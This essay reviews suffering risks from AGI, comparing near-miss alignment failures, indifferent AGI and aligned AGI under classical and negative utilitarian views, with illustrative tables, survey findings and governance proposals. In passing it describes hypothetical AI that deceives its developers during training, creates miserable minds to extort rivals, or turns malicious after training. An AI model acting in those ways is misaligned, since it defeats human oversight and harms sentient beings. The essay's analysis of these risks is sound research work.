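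Sotala and Gloor argue from evolution that an AGI's subroutines might suffer. Pain evolved as a way to guide animals' behavior, so it may be the simplest way. An AGI that needed millions of workers might therefore build them to feel pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to live with each other, but an AGI with no rivals would have no such reason to care about its workers.

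Happiness might not make up for this pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and relationships over time. An AGI that gave its workers everything they needed for their jobs might have little use for play. Its workers could then feel fear and distress but almost no joy, and such a future would be bad on both the classical and negative views.

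This argument is speculative at every step. Evolution can only modify existing animals, while an AGI could design its workers from scratch and might find a better control signal than pain. Sotala and Gloor mention David Pearce's idea of minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would always feel good but feel better when they did the right thing. An indifferent AGI would choose such a design only if it worked at least as well. We also don't know what suffering requires. An AGI would create large numbers of suffering workers without trying to if simple algorithms can suffer, but it might create very few if suffering requires a specific kind of self-model.

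Mind crime is easier to imagine because accurate simulations are useful for many goals. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AGI might simulate people in detail to study human psychology and delete them afterwards. It might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilizations, which would repeat the suffering of wild animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that relieving the simulated animals' suffering could make the results less accurate, so an AGI would have a reason not to intervene. An AGI could also create miserable minds to extort a rival that cared about suffering.

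An indifferent AGI might use only a small share of its resources for simulations, while the AGI in MisconfiguredMinds would use as much as possible to create minds. But total suffering also depends on intensity. If an indifferent AGI used 1% as many resources for simulations, and the suffering in them were 100 times as bad as severe depression, the total suffering would be the same in both scenarios.

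Flawed realizations can also result from mistakes about what matters most, even if the AGI understands happiness perfectly. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AGI that learned its values from human behavior and history might give such ideas too much weight and allow suffering that nearly everyone alive today would want to prevent. They warn that small changes to a plan for utopia may lead to much more suffering than a goal completely unlike ours.

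### The near-miss curve

If near misses are worse than indifference, alignment research could increase expected suffering before reducing it. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, which relates tax rates to government revenue. Revenue is zero at a 0% rate and also at 100%, because nobody would bother to earn taxable income, and it is highest somewhere in between.

Similarly, he thinks near-miss risk would be practically zero with no alignment research, because nobody would be pointing AGI towards human values, and zero with perfect research, because AGI would be fully aligned. An intermediate amount of research might produce an AGI that is close to human values without reaching them, so the risk must peak somewhere between the two extremes. More research increases the risk before the peak and reduces it afterwards.

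The next example has three possible outcomes. An indifferent AGI produces no happiness and 5 units of suffering. A near miss produces 20 units of happiness and 60 of suffering. An aligned AGI produces 100 units of happiness and 8 of suffering, since some suffering might remain even if the AGI works as intended. These numbers and the probabilities in the table are illustrations, not estimates. Each row represents more alignment research than the one above, and the last column recalculates the absolute score assuming an indifferent AGI produces 30 units of suffering instead of 5.

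| Chance of indifferent / near-miss / aligned AGI | Classical | Weak, k = 3 | Absolute | Absolute, if indifferent AGI causes 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | −5 | −15 | −5 | −30 |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 1.2 | −20.4 | −10.8 | −30.8 |
| 40% / 20% / 40% | 26.8 | −7.6 | −17.2 | −27.2 |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 69.1 | 43.3 | −12.9 | −15.4 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 92 | 76 | −8 | −8 |

Research that moves the chances from 80/10/10 to 40/20/40 doubles the chance of a near miss but quadruples the chance of an aligned AGI. Expected value rises from 1.2 to 26.8 under classical utilitarianism, and from −20.4 to −7.6 under weak negative utilitarianism with k = 3. Under absolute negative utilitarianism, it falls from −10.8 to −17.2, because expected suffering rises by 6.4 units and the additional happiness doesn't count.

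Expected happiness rises by 32 units, so a weak negative utilitarian approves of this research if 32 is greater than 6.4k, that is, if k is below 5. Someone with k = 6 opposes it.

If an indifferent AGI causes 30 units of suffering instead of 5, the same research raises the expected value under absolute negative utilitarianism from −30.8 to −27.2. The absolute negative utilitarian then supports the research too, as does a weak negative utilitarian with any value of k. The research reduces expected suffering if the indifferent AGI causes more than 21 units and increases it if the AGI causes fewer. Two people who hold the same theory can therefore disagree about alignment research because they disagree about how much suffering an indifferent AGI would cause, while a classical and an absolute negative utilitarian can agree about it.

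The table also shows that the chance of a near miss and the total value follow different curves. The chance of a near miss is highest in the middle row, but the classical value rises throughout, and the weak value is lowest one row earlier. If an indifferent AGI causes 5 units of suffering, the absolute value is lowest in the middle row, but it is still −8 with perfect research, which is worse than the −5 with no research. An absolute negative utilitarian who accepted these numbers would object to aligned AGI itself as well as to near misses.

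### Tomasik's doubts about whether near misses are worse

Tomasik stresses that his curve shows only the risk of suffering from near misses. He doesn't think it's obvious that near misses cause more suffering overall than indifferent or aligned AGIs, and he gives two reasons for doubt.

The AGI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid causing the worst agony, such as torture or being eaten alive. An indifferent AGI would not avoid it when running its simulations. This difference matters most on the lexical threshold view. Suppose 2 of the indifferent AGI's 5 units of suffering are torture, while a near miss and an aligned AGI cause none. Research that moves the chances from 80/10/10 to 40/20/40 would then halve expected torture, from 1.6 to 0.8 units. A threshold negative utilitarian would support this research even though it increases total suffering.

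His other reason is that a near-miss AGI might misunderstand sentience so badly that it created far fewer sentient minds than an aligned AGI would, and so perhaps caused less suffering. If the near miss in the example causes no suffering, expected suffering rises only from 4.8 to 5.2 units. It still rises because the aligned AGI causes more suffering than the indifferent one.

However, Tomasik thinks SignFlip and similar but more realistic failures could be so devastating that they make near misses the most dangerous category, even if such failures are very unlikely. If one near miss in 1,000 were like SignFlip and caused a million units of suffering, the average near miss would cause about 1,060 units instead of 60. The research would then lower the classical value by about 74, so even a classical utilitarian would oppose it. The break-even point for the indifferent AGI would rise from 21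 units to about 271. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have firm opinions on which consideration is stronger. The example shows why this is hard to judge, since the answer can depend almost entirely on a rare outcome whose probability nobody can measure.

### Which side of the peak we are on

Tomasik doesn't estimate where current research lies on his curve. The most detailed argument about this is in a 2021 forum discussion, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*. MichaelStJules started it by asking why we should expect safety work to prevent more suffering than it causes, given that some futures in which AI wipes us out would contain very little suffering.

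A participant called steve2152, who disclosed a conflict of interest, answered with an analogy to a dartboard. The bullseye is the peaceful and prosperous future that nearly everyone wants. Some areas around it have very negative scores, and missing the board scores zero, because an AGI with a random goal would have no interest in creating minds. He thought we would hit the board by default, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they intend and the obvious techniques would get them at least roughly there, so better aim would bring us closer to the bullseye. If we would otherwise miss the board, improving our aim could be harmful.

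If he is right, a near miss is the most likely outcome without the research, and the research makes aligned AGI more likely instead. Suppose it cuts the chance of a near miss from 60% to 20% and raises the chance of aligned AGI from 30% to 70%, while the remaining 10% and the original amounts of suffering stay the same. Expected suffering then falls from 38.9 to 18.1 units, so even an absolute negative utilitarian would support the research.

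MichaelStJules wasn't convinced. He saw a continuum between a random goal and a perfect one, and asked why research should increase the risk at one end but reduce it at the other. An AGI closer to human values might be more interested in creating sentient beings, and might get into worse conflicts with others. So research could make near misses rarer but also make each one worse.

This is a good objection to treating near misses as a single outcome, as the table does. But steve2152's argument requires only that moving from a typical near miss to an aligned AGI is an improvement overall, even if some steps towards the bullseye aren't. An overall improvement is plausible if aligned AGIs cause much less suffering than near misses do.

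His claim that we will hit the board looks stronger now than in 2021, because AI companies build their most capable systems from language models. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, models trained on human text seem to internalize notions of human values and traits. An AGI built this way would probably have a concept of suffering close to ours, unlike one programmed from scratch to make paperclips. The models that became malicious after training on bad advice are some further evidence of this, since they behaved like human villains rather than systems with random goals.

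But an AGI could have a concept of suffering without caring about it. Tomasik expects that even a near-miss AGI would eventually understand what its makers intended, but might not care. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it plausible that very capable systems will have "alien personas" that human intuition can't help us predict, and acknowledges that its approach is a bet on the first powerful systems resembling today's. And steve2152 limited his claim to the kind of AGI he works on. He thought a system that deceived its developers during training could end up with a random goal, such as wanting its field of view to be all white, despite reasonable efforts to prevent this.

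A mathematical result suggests that the far side of the curve could fall slowly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models training as a test that an AI passes if its values differ from human values in at most a certain share of possible states of the world. The paper calls an AI's values catastrophic if optimizing for them pushes human value to its lowest possible level as the AI becomes more powerful. If humans consider no state perfect but prefer some states to others, the test rules out catastrophic values only if it allows no errors.

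In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. Humans assign these states values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for a train crash. An AI that agrees about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1 is right about 75% of the states, yet it will always choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million states, and a single error among them could still lead the AI to choose a crash.

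This shows that a catastrophic AI could pass the test, but not that one probably would. An error would have to fall on a terrible state and raise its value above that of every other state. The model also isn't specific to suffering. But it does support an assumption of near-miss arguments by showing that a small distance from human values doesn't guarantee a small loss.

Another of the paper's theorems shows that if humans consider some states perfect, and assign at least three different values overall, catastrophic values must be wrong about all of the perfect states and at least one other. On the absolute negative view, every state without suffering is perfect, while on the classical view perfect states are probably very rare. If a tenth of all states contain no suffering, an AI would have to be wrong about more than a tenth of all states before its values could be catastrophic on the absolute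 view. This supports Tomasik's claim that a negative goal is safer against this kind of mistake, but partly because the absolute view counts an empty universe as perfect.

These arguments give us some reason to think that more alignment research now makes near misses less likely, mainly because developers will point their systems roughly towards human values anyway. We can learn much less from them about whether it reduces total suffering. Sotala and Gloor expected in 2017 that general alignment work would probably reduce the risk of enormous suffering, because an aligned AGI would avoid creating suffering subroutines and could stop others from causing suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk is more cautious in its guide. Besides near misses, it worries that an AGI aligned with typical human values might spread sentient life without preventing serious suffering, and that malevolent people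 could use alignment techniques to control a powerful AI. It concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. In its annual review for 2025, the Center describes developing tools to evaluate whether even its own projects would reduce s-risks or make things worse.

MichaelStJules thinks this uncertainty may be too deep for us to tell whether most safety research is good or bad in expectation. In reply, steve2152 compares two equally skilled teams that each have an hour to prepare for a new board game. One studies the rules, and the other throws them away and watches television. Neither team gets any feedback before the game starts, but he would bet on the team that studied. The comparison works for research on how to avoid near misses, such as checking what happens if a sign flips. It works less well for alignment research in general, because both teams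 agree on what counts as winning, and people who disagree about the value of happiness may not.

### Making a failure less harmful

Tomasik thinks that people who worry about near misses can probably achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research. There are several proposals for avoiding near misses.

Sotala and Gloor propose fail-safe methods, which limit the damage if alignment fails. They think it is much easier to give an AI a goal that merely avoids creating enormous suffering than one that captures everything humans value. One option is a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if the main goal doesn't meet certain safety criteria. For example, the AGI in MisconfiguredMinds could create a thousand minds, let people examine them, and stop if the minds were miserable. It is difficult to choose criteria that people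 with different values accept and to make sure the criteria trigger the fallback at the right time. Sotala and Gloor also warn against using the reduction of suffering as the fallback goal if there are several powerful AIs, because it would invite extortion.

Cross and colleagues favor designs that optimize less. A quantilizer, for example, picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of always taking the top one. With 20 railway switches and a fraction of 1%, a quantilizer that overvalued a single crash would cause it about once in 10,500 tries, while a maximizer would cause it every time. This helps against isolated errors, but in MisconfiguredMinds every plan that fills the universe with minds of the flawed design would get a high score, so a quantilizer might well pick one.

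Yudkowsky's preferred solution, an AGI limited to approved tasks, would also avoid this mistake. In the forum discussion, steve2152 argued that safety researchers might recommend such limits, so we shouldn't assume that their work always brings AGI closer to our values. MichaelStJules replied that safety research is hard to separate in practice from attempts to give an AGI the full range of human values, because research on how AIs learn values could lead someone to make such an attempt anyway.

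The Center on Long-Term Risk studies personas in order to change what kind of failure we get. If an AI ends up misaligned, the group would rather it be indifferent than malicious, and stay on Earth than settle space. This work can appeal to both sides of the dispute about happiness. Suppose the chances stay at 40/20/40, but researchers halve the suffering in a near miss from 60 units to 30. The classical value rises from 26.8 to 32.8, the weak value with k = 3 from −7.6 to 10.4, and the absolute value from −17.2 to −11.2.

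## An AI that works as intended while a minority suffers

An AI could also cause enormous suffering without any error in its design. Suppose an aligned AGI does what its makers want and nearly everyone under it is happy, but a small share of minds suffer terribly because its makers give little weight to their welfare. These minds might be farm animals, digital workers, or prisoners of a regime that the AGI keeps in power.

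Animals are an obvious example, because most people already tolerate their suffering. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart describes a study he and Ronen Bar did of intergovernmental AI frameworks. They found that the frameworks systematically exclude animals' interests, and the few that mention animals usually treat them as resources or parts of an ecosystem. Stewart worries that AI could make this neglect permanent. Even an AI that works as intended could help a small group seize power worldwide and intensify factory farming, or cause mass unemployment that leaves animal advocates without the time and money to campaign.

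Digital workers might suffer even earlier, while their makers are aligning them. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a simulated human brain that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of trial and error before she can think coherently, and for part of that time her mind resembles a dream or a psychosis. The company then confines her for safety tests. Bradley and Saad argue that standard alignment techniques, such as confinement, surveillance and changing a system's goals, could seriously wrong any AI that merits moral consideration. They recommend delaying such systems until people have resolved these problems.

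### The break-even share

Let f be the share of minds that are happy, each with h units of happiness. Each of the others has s units of suffering. On the weak negative view, the average value per mind is fh − k(1 − f)s, where k is the extra weight on suffering. The future is better than an empty one when:

fh > k(1 − f)s

Solving for f gives the happy share that the future has to exceed:

f > ks / (h + ks)

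Setting k to 1 gives the classical answer. The table shows the break-even share when suffering is as intense as happiness and when it is 50 times as intense, which is an invented figure.

| Weight on suffering | Break-even if s = h | Break-even if s = 50h |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (classical) | 50% | 98.04% |
| k = 3 | 75% | 99.34% |
| k = 15 | 93.75% | 99.87% |

Suppose 99% of minds are at +1 and 1% are at −50. The classical total per mind is 0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49. If suffering is weighted by k = 3, the total is 0.99 − 1.50 = −0.51. The total is negative when k is above 1.98. If only 0.5% of minds were suffering, the totals would be about +0.75 and +0.25, so the future would be good on both views.

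The absolute view has no break-even share below 100%. It scores this future at −0.50 per mind, and the score would be negative even if only one mind in a trillion suffered. Population size also matters more on this view. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* gives as one reason for concern about the future that a disaster can harm more individuals when more exist. If the population grows from a billion to a trillion with the same shares, total suffering rises from 500 million units to 500 billion. An absolute negative utilitarian and someone with k = 3 would both oppose that growth, while a classical utilitarian would welcome it.

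On the threshold view, the future's value depends on what life at −50 is like. If that life is hard but its suffering doesn't reach the threshold, happiness can outweigh it, and the future can score the same +0.49 as on the classical view. If it is torture, the future ranks below an empty one even with a single prisoner.

Negative and classical utilitarians agree much more about what to do once such a future exists. If its rulers could raise the suffering minds to +1 without making anyone else worse off, the classical total would rise from 0.49 to 1. Making the happy minds happier would add as much only if their happiness rose by more than half. A classical utilitarian therefore has a strong reason to help the minority, even without giving suffering extra weight.

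A classical utilitarian may have to accept the suffering if the majority's happiness depends on it. Suppose digital workers produce the majority's wealth. Freeing them would raise their welfare from −50 to 0 but lower everyone else's from 1 to 0.4. The classical total would fall from 0.49 to about 0.40, so a classical utilitarian would keep the workers as they are. Anyone who gives suffering more than about 1.19 times the weight of happiness (k > 1.19) would free them.

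A share can also mislead by leaving out some of those who suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, count tens of billions of animals living in misery every year, and think the suffering from animal farming may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If 8 billion people were at +1 and 32 billion farm animals at −0.5 (these numbers are also invented), only 20% of these minds would be happy and the classical total would be −8 billion. The people in charge might still think nearly everyone was doing well if they counted only people.

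Some people will object to weighing one individual's suffering against other individuals' happiness at all. Suppose Emma spends 5 million years at −50, and her company then runs a billion happy copies of her for a year each at +1. The copies' happiness outweighs her suffering on the classical view, and on the weak view if k is below 4. But if the company wronged Emma, creating happy copies doesn't change that. Utilitarians of either kind can count her suffering, but they give no separate weight to the complaint that she suffered while others benefited. Bradley and Saad describe one individual rather than a population of digital minds because this makes the ethical problems easier to appreciate.

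### How people weigh happy lives against unhappy ones

Psychologists have tested how much happiness people think it takes to make up for suffering. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In one experiment, with 474 Americans, some participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. On average, they said about 76% would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world. Others imagined that everyone spent some time in each state, and on average they wanted people to be happy 75% of the time.

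These answers mean that respondents wanted about three happy people for every unhappy one. At the break-even point, this ratio equals ks/h, so a ratio of three could come from the weak view with k = 3, if suffering and happiness are equally intense. It could also come from a classical utilitarian who thinks that torture is three times as intense as falling in love. Caviola and colleagues ran another experiment, with 278 people, to separate the two explanations.

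In this version the experiences were mild and equally intense, and participants were told that anyone in the imagined population would consider an hour of each, taken together, exactly neutral. The average answers fell to 62% of people and 60% of the time, or roughly 1.5 to 1. This suggests that people give suffering some extra weight, but about half as much as the first result seemed to show. But 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as a classical utilitarian would, and 51% was the most common answer.

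Ord's objection about trades of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness also applies to the participants who asked for more happiness. People who are happy 55% of the time consider their own lives good, but the average participant would not. Caviola and colleagues point out that this isn't a contradiction, because moral judgements can differ from what the affected people want. Still, giving suffering extra weight overrides those people's own view of their lives.

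Another experiment casts doubt on whether participants were using any exchange rate. It gave 356 people a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss), with −1 as very mild unhappiness and 1 as very mild happiness. The last column of the table below gives the classical break-even share, assuming "mild" means 1 point on the scale and "extreme" means 100.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share required | Classical break-even |
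|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 50% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 50% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1% |

When the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, participants asked for a smaller share of happy people than a classical utilitarian would. They asked for 82%, which gives a world that scores −17.2 per person even with k = 1. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, they asked for 62 times the share a classical utilitarian would. No single value of k fits both answers. People seem to have judged mainly by whether a clear majority was happy, and adjusted only a little for how intense the happiness or suffering was. The survey is therefore weak evidence for any particular k.

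A future in which 99% of minds are happy easily meets all these averages, but it might not be enough if people had to create that future themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports another finding from Caviola and colleagues that, on average, people wanted about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. A ratio of 99 to 1 falls just short of that, though a few participants with very high ratios could account for much of the average.

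An older pilot study had a similar result. In 2001 Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All refused, and all but one thought no number of beneficiaries would be enough. Their answers resemble the threshold view, but the sample was tiny. The question was also about what people would do themselves, and someone can refuse to hurt a stranger without thinking the outcome would be worse.

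The pattern was different when Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to rate the addition of one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person to a world of a million neutral people. On a scale where 4 meant "equally good", adding the happy person scored 5.06 and adding the unhappy one scored 3.08. These scores are about equally far from 4, so the participants accepted neither the intuition of neutrality nor the Asymmetry. The researchers had expected participants to give more weight to the unhappy person and called the result surprising.

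In other experiments, people judged it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare. Neither classical nor negative utilitarians can accept that. People who were prompted to reflect had a stronger preference for the world with better total welfare, which suggests that some of these answers were first impressions.

The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the paper. Reinstein, who summarised their reports, considered the paper a strong start that needs follow-up work. He noted that one evaluator's concerns might make any such exercise less meaningful, though he thought further studies could address some of them.

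Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle the moral question. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and our intuitions is a problem for the theory or for the intuitions. A classical utilitarian can attribute the extra weight people give to suffering to negativity bias, the tendency to react more strongly to bad events than to good ones. A weak negative utilitarian can answer that we may react more strongly to suffering because it really is worse. The survey counts most against the claim that common sense supports the absolute view, since the average participant accepted a world in which about 240 people in 1,000 felt as if someone were torturing them.

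### Governing AI to prevent suffering

Jonathan Leighton, who directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, and David Veldran think that AI governance has largely overlooked this problem. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, published in July, argue that aligning powerful AI with our present values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment". It could preserve our moral failings and make them permanent. They divide the risks into three categories:

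- Human misuse of AI includes repression by governments, AI-enabled weapons, more efficient factory farming, and companies that create suffering AI systems as a by-product of other goals.
- Uncontrolled misaligned AI might exploit people as resources or cause suffering as a side effect.
- Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values might spread factory farming and wild animal suffering, create suffering digital minds, or block moral progress.

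They particularly emphasize aligned AI with flawed values. *AI Moral Alignment* presents a similar concern as a paradox: people hope to prevent disasters by aligning AI with human values, but those values have already led to many of the harms they fear.

Leighton and Veldran recommend that policymakers and developers prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally on the basis of compassionate values.

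Human control alone would do little for the neglected minority. If humans are indifferent to farm animals, the animals will suffer whether humans keep control or lose it to an AI that shares their indifference. Leighton and Veldran would classify the harm as misuse if humans keep control. Control does preserve the chance that people will change their minds later, which could be worth a great deal over a long future. But the recommendation depends on the other three, because somebody has to want to use that control to help.

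Leighton and Veldran's table of scenarios also includes a misaligned AI's "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life. An absolute negative utilitarian would rank the resulting world first. Leighton and Veldran list it as a risk, so giving priority to preventing suffering evidently doesn't commit them to that ranking.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes a field of research rather than a set of policies. Researchers would study how institutions, laws and norms could make AI reduce suffering as effectively as possible. They would compare problems by how much suffering is at stake, how solvable they are and how few people are working on them. They would also check whether mainstream proposals, often supported for reasons such as national security or extinction risk, would reduce suffering too, and how to change those that wouldn't. The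 Center argues that this work should appeal even to people who don't prioritize suffering, because virtually every plausible moral theory treats suffering as very important.

That argument is right about the example with 1% at −50, where even a classical utilitarian would think helping the minority does more good than a 50% increase in everyone else's happiness. But people can agree that suffering is important and still disagree about how much of a limited budget should go to reducing it. Someone who thinks the future will be overwhelmingly happy may accept everything the Center claims and still prefer to spend the money on making sure there is a future.

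AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives another reason to be cautious about both proposals. It criticises a wider way of thinking in which AGI is humanity's most urgent question, ahead of democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability. This criticism applies to the parts of both proposals about a distant future full of digital minds, but much less to Leighton and Veldran's examples of misuse, which include workplace surveillance, addictive products and factory farming. Leighton's *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* likewise begins with dying patients who can't get morphine.

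Another problem is the breadth of their list of suffering risks, which includes both unemployment and astronomical numbers of suffering digital minds. A regulator with limited time needs to know which to address first, and the four recommendations don't rank them. The Center's comparison of problems could help, if anyone can estimate how much suffering each one involves. Such estimates are hard even for chickens, which we know far more about than digital minds. Norwood and Shields, the two experts who rated the welfare of farm animals, disagreed about whether chickens raised for meat have lives worth living.

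The effects of changing society's values are also harder to predict than those of changing one design feature. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that targeted work, such as research on AI designs less prone to destructive conflict, may be preferable to broad work because it affects fewer things and so can backfire in fewer ways. Broad work, such as promoting norms against risking large-scale suffering, could improve more possible futures. Calls for compassionate values are broad work, and people do not agree on what such values require of an AI.

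Stewart's proposals are easier to evaluate because they name specific laws. Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union already requires full regard for the welfare of animals as sentient beings, including in policies on technological development. He proposes amending the EU's AI Act so that mandatory assessments cover risks to animals, and banning AI systems that directly inflict suffering on them. As far as he knows, Serbia is the only country with ethical guidelines for AI that mention animal wellbeing. Legislators don't need a theory of value to adopt his proposals, which would protect animals, a group we already know can suffer, but would do nothing for digital workers.

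### How one moral error could lose most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill give classical utilitarians a reason not to consider the future with a suffering minority a success, even though its total value is positive. In an essay from the same series as MacAskill's *Better Futures*, they argue that a future can avoid every obvious catastrophe and still lose most of its possible value through a single moral mistake.

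They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, counts as 1. A future is "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, meaning it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. If the best feasible future has everyone at +1, the future with 1% at −50 is worth 0.49 to a classical utilitarian, so the error that affects that 1% removes more than half of the possible value. This future falls just short of mostly great, and she should prefer the coin toss to having it for certain.

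Moorhouse and MacAskill think that errors of this size are easy to make. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people with very little suffering. It could still go wrong in ways that its people never notice:

- They might own digital minds as property and leave them much worse off than they could be.
- They might give digital minds full voting rights and lose everything distinctively human, if that is what matters.
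- They might allow some suffering out of respect for autonomy, when suffering should count for far more.
- They might stay on one planet when the best future would fill many galaxies.

There is often no safe option, because what one moral view requires is a catastrophe under another. The choice between filling distant galaxies and leaving them empty is an example.

To show how one flaw can remove most of a future's value, they suggest treating value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.78, but a value of only 0.08. If five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034.

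The result depends on how high the factors are and whether they vary together. If society could reliably score 0.95 on all five, the value would be 0.77. The factors might also rise and fall together, since people who learn to take animals seriously may find it easier to take digital minds seriously. The model shows that a high average is compatible with a very low value, but it can't show how often that will happen.

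It also leaves out the main point of disagreement with negative utilitarians. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't fall below 0, so in this model an error can at worst make the future worthless. The suffering minority can make it worse than extinction. With k = 3, a future with everyone at +1 is still worth 1, but the future with 1% at −50 is worth −0.51. The error reduces the future's value by 1.51, about one and a half times what the future would have been worth without it.

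Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this asymmetry in discussing views on which value has an upper limit. They find that whether such views are easier to satisfy depends largely on when the limit applies, even though a modest amount of happiness could already come close to it.

Suppose we apply limits to the good and the bad separately and then add the results. If one solar system of happy people gets more than halfway to the limit on goods, one solar system of equally intense suffering gets more than halfway to an equal limit on bads. A civilization spread across 20 billion galaxies would then fail to be mostly great if it contained one star system's worth of suffering. With 1% of its minds at −50, it would reach both limits, and its value would be about 0 however happy the other 99% were. If the limit on bads were three times as high, its value would be about −2. If there were no limit on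 bads, enough suffering would outweigh any utopia.

If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the same civilization counts as nearly perfect at k = 1, where its balance is enormous and positive, but has an enormous negative balance at k = 3. A small change in k or in the suffering share can therefore move a very large future from one of the best to far worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this sensitivity implausible. They also warn that if bads have no limit, such views may favor extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-perfect one.

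They illustrate the stakes with two strategies. A safety-focused strategy has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table shows the expected values, calculated from their illustrative scores on the assumption that dystopia is the worst feasible future. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 when value has no limits and 0.8 in the other rows. Dystopia scores −1 in the first two rows and −10,000 in the last.

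| Limits on value | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| On goods and bads | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| On goods only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

A classical utilitarian belongs in the first row and takes the gamble. A weak negative utilitarian who also accepts no limits gives the dystopia k times the weight, and prefers safety if k is above about 6.5. When only goods have a limit, the gamble is far worse than certain extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that if we keep lowering the limit on goods, we approach absolute negative utilitarianism.

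The scale doesn't work for absolute negative utilitarianism because, on that view, no future is better than extinction, so nothing can serve as 1. Nobody can lose most of the value of the future either, because it has no positive value to lose. An absolute negative utilitarian can agree that one moral error could ruin the future, but only in the sense that it could add suffering.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a near-best future is a narrow target. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), they conclude that people would have to try very hard to reach one, and ask whether groups with different values could get there through compromise and trade. The suffering minority may be one of the easier cases for compromise. Its members suffer from neglect, and if the majority doesn't depend on their labor, a small group that cares about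 them might need to offer the majority very little in return for their relief.

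## Dividing effort between preventing extinction and preventing suffering

In an example with invented numbers, a donor must divide a fixed budget between two projects. Spending it all on the first would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, while spending it all on the second would lower the chance of the worst AI outcomes by 0.1 points. Preventing either disaster leads to an ordinary future, which has 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. Extinction leaves an empty universe, and the worst outcome has no happiness and 2,000 units of suffering.

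| Value function | Gain from the extinction project | Gain from the worst-case project |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 9 | 2.9 |
| Weak, k = 3 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Weak, k = 15 | −5 | 29.5 |
| Absolute | −1 | 1.9 |

A weak negative utilitarian prefers the second project only when k is above about 3.1, and considers the first harmful when k is above 10. The lexical and absolute views both favor the second project, because the first increases expected suffering and the second reduces it.

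If every dollar did the same amount of good, each of these people would give everything to one project. But donors tend to fund the best opportunities first, so later dollars tend to do less good, and it can make sense to split the budget once one project has plenty of money.

### Downside-focused and upside-focused values

In 2018, Lukas Gloor, who proposed tranquilism, sorted value systems by what they recommend in practice. He calls a value system downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends bringing about very good futures.

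Whether someone is upside-focused or downside-focused depends on their beliefs about the facts as well as their values. Classical utilitarians are upside-focused if they think we can create far more happiness than the suffering we can prevent, and downside-focused if they think attempts to create happiness will nearly always fail. Gloor guesses that a weak negative utilitarian is downside-focused if she gives extreme suffering at least 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as much weight as the best happiness technology could create. In the table, the switch to a downside focus comes at 3.1 only because of the numbers chosen for it.

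Gloor explains why downside-focused people should concentrate on the worst futures rather than on perfecting ordinary ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth continues as it is, with 1 unit of suffering, and a 10% chance that space settlement goes terribly wrong and creates a million units. Turning the first future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 expected units of suffering, while lowering the chance of the second by one percentage point would prevent about 10,000.

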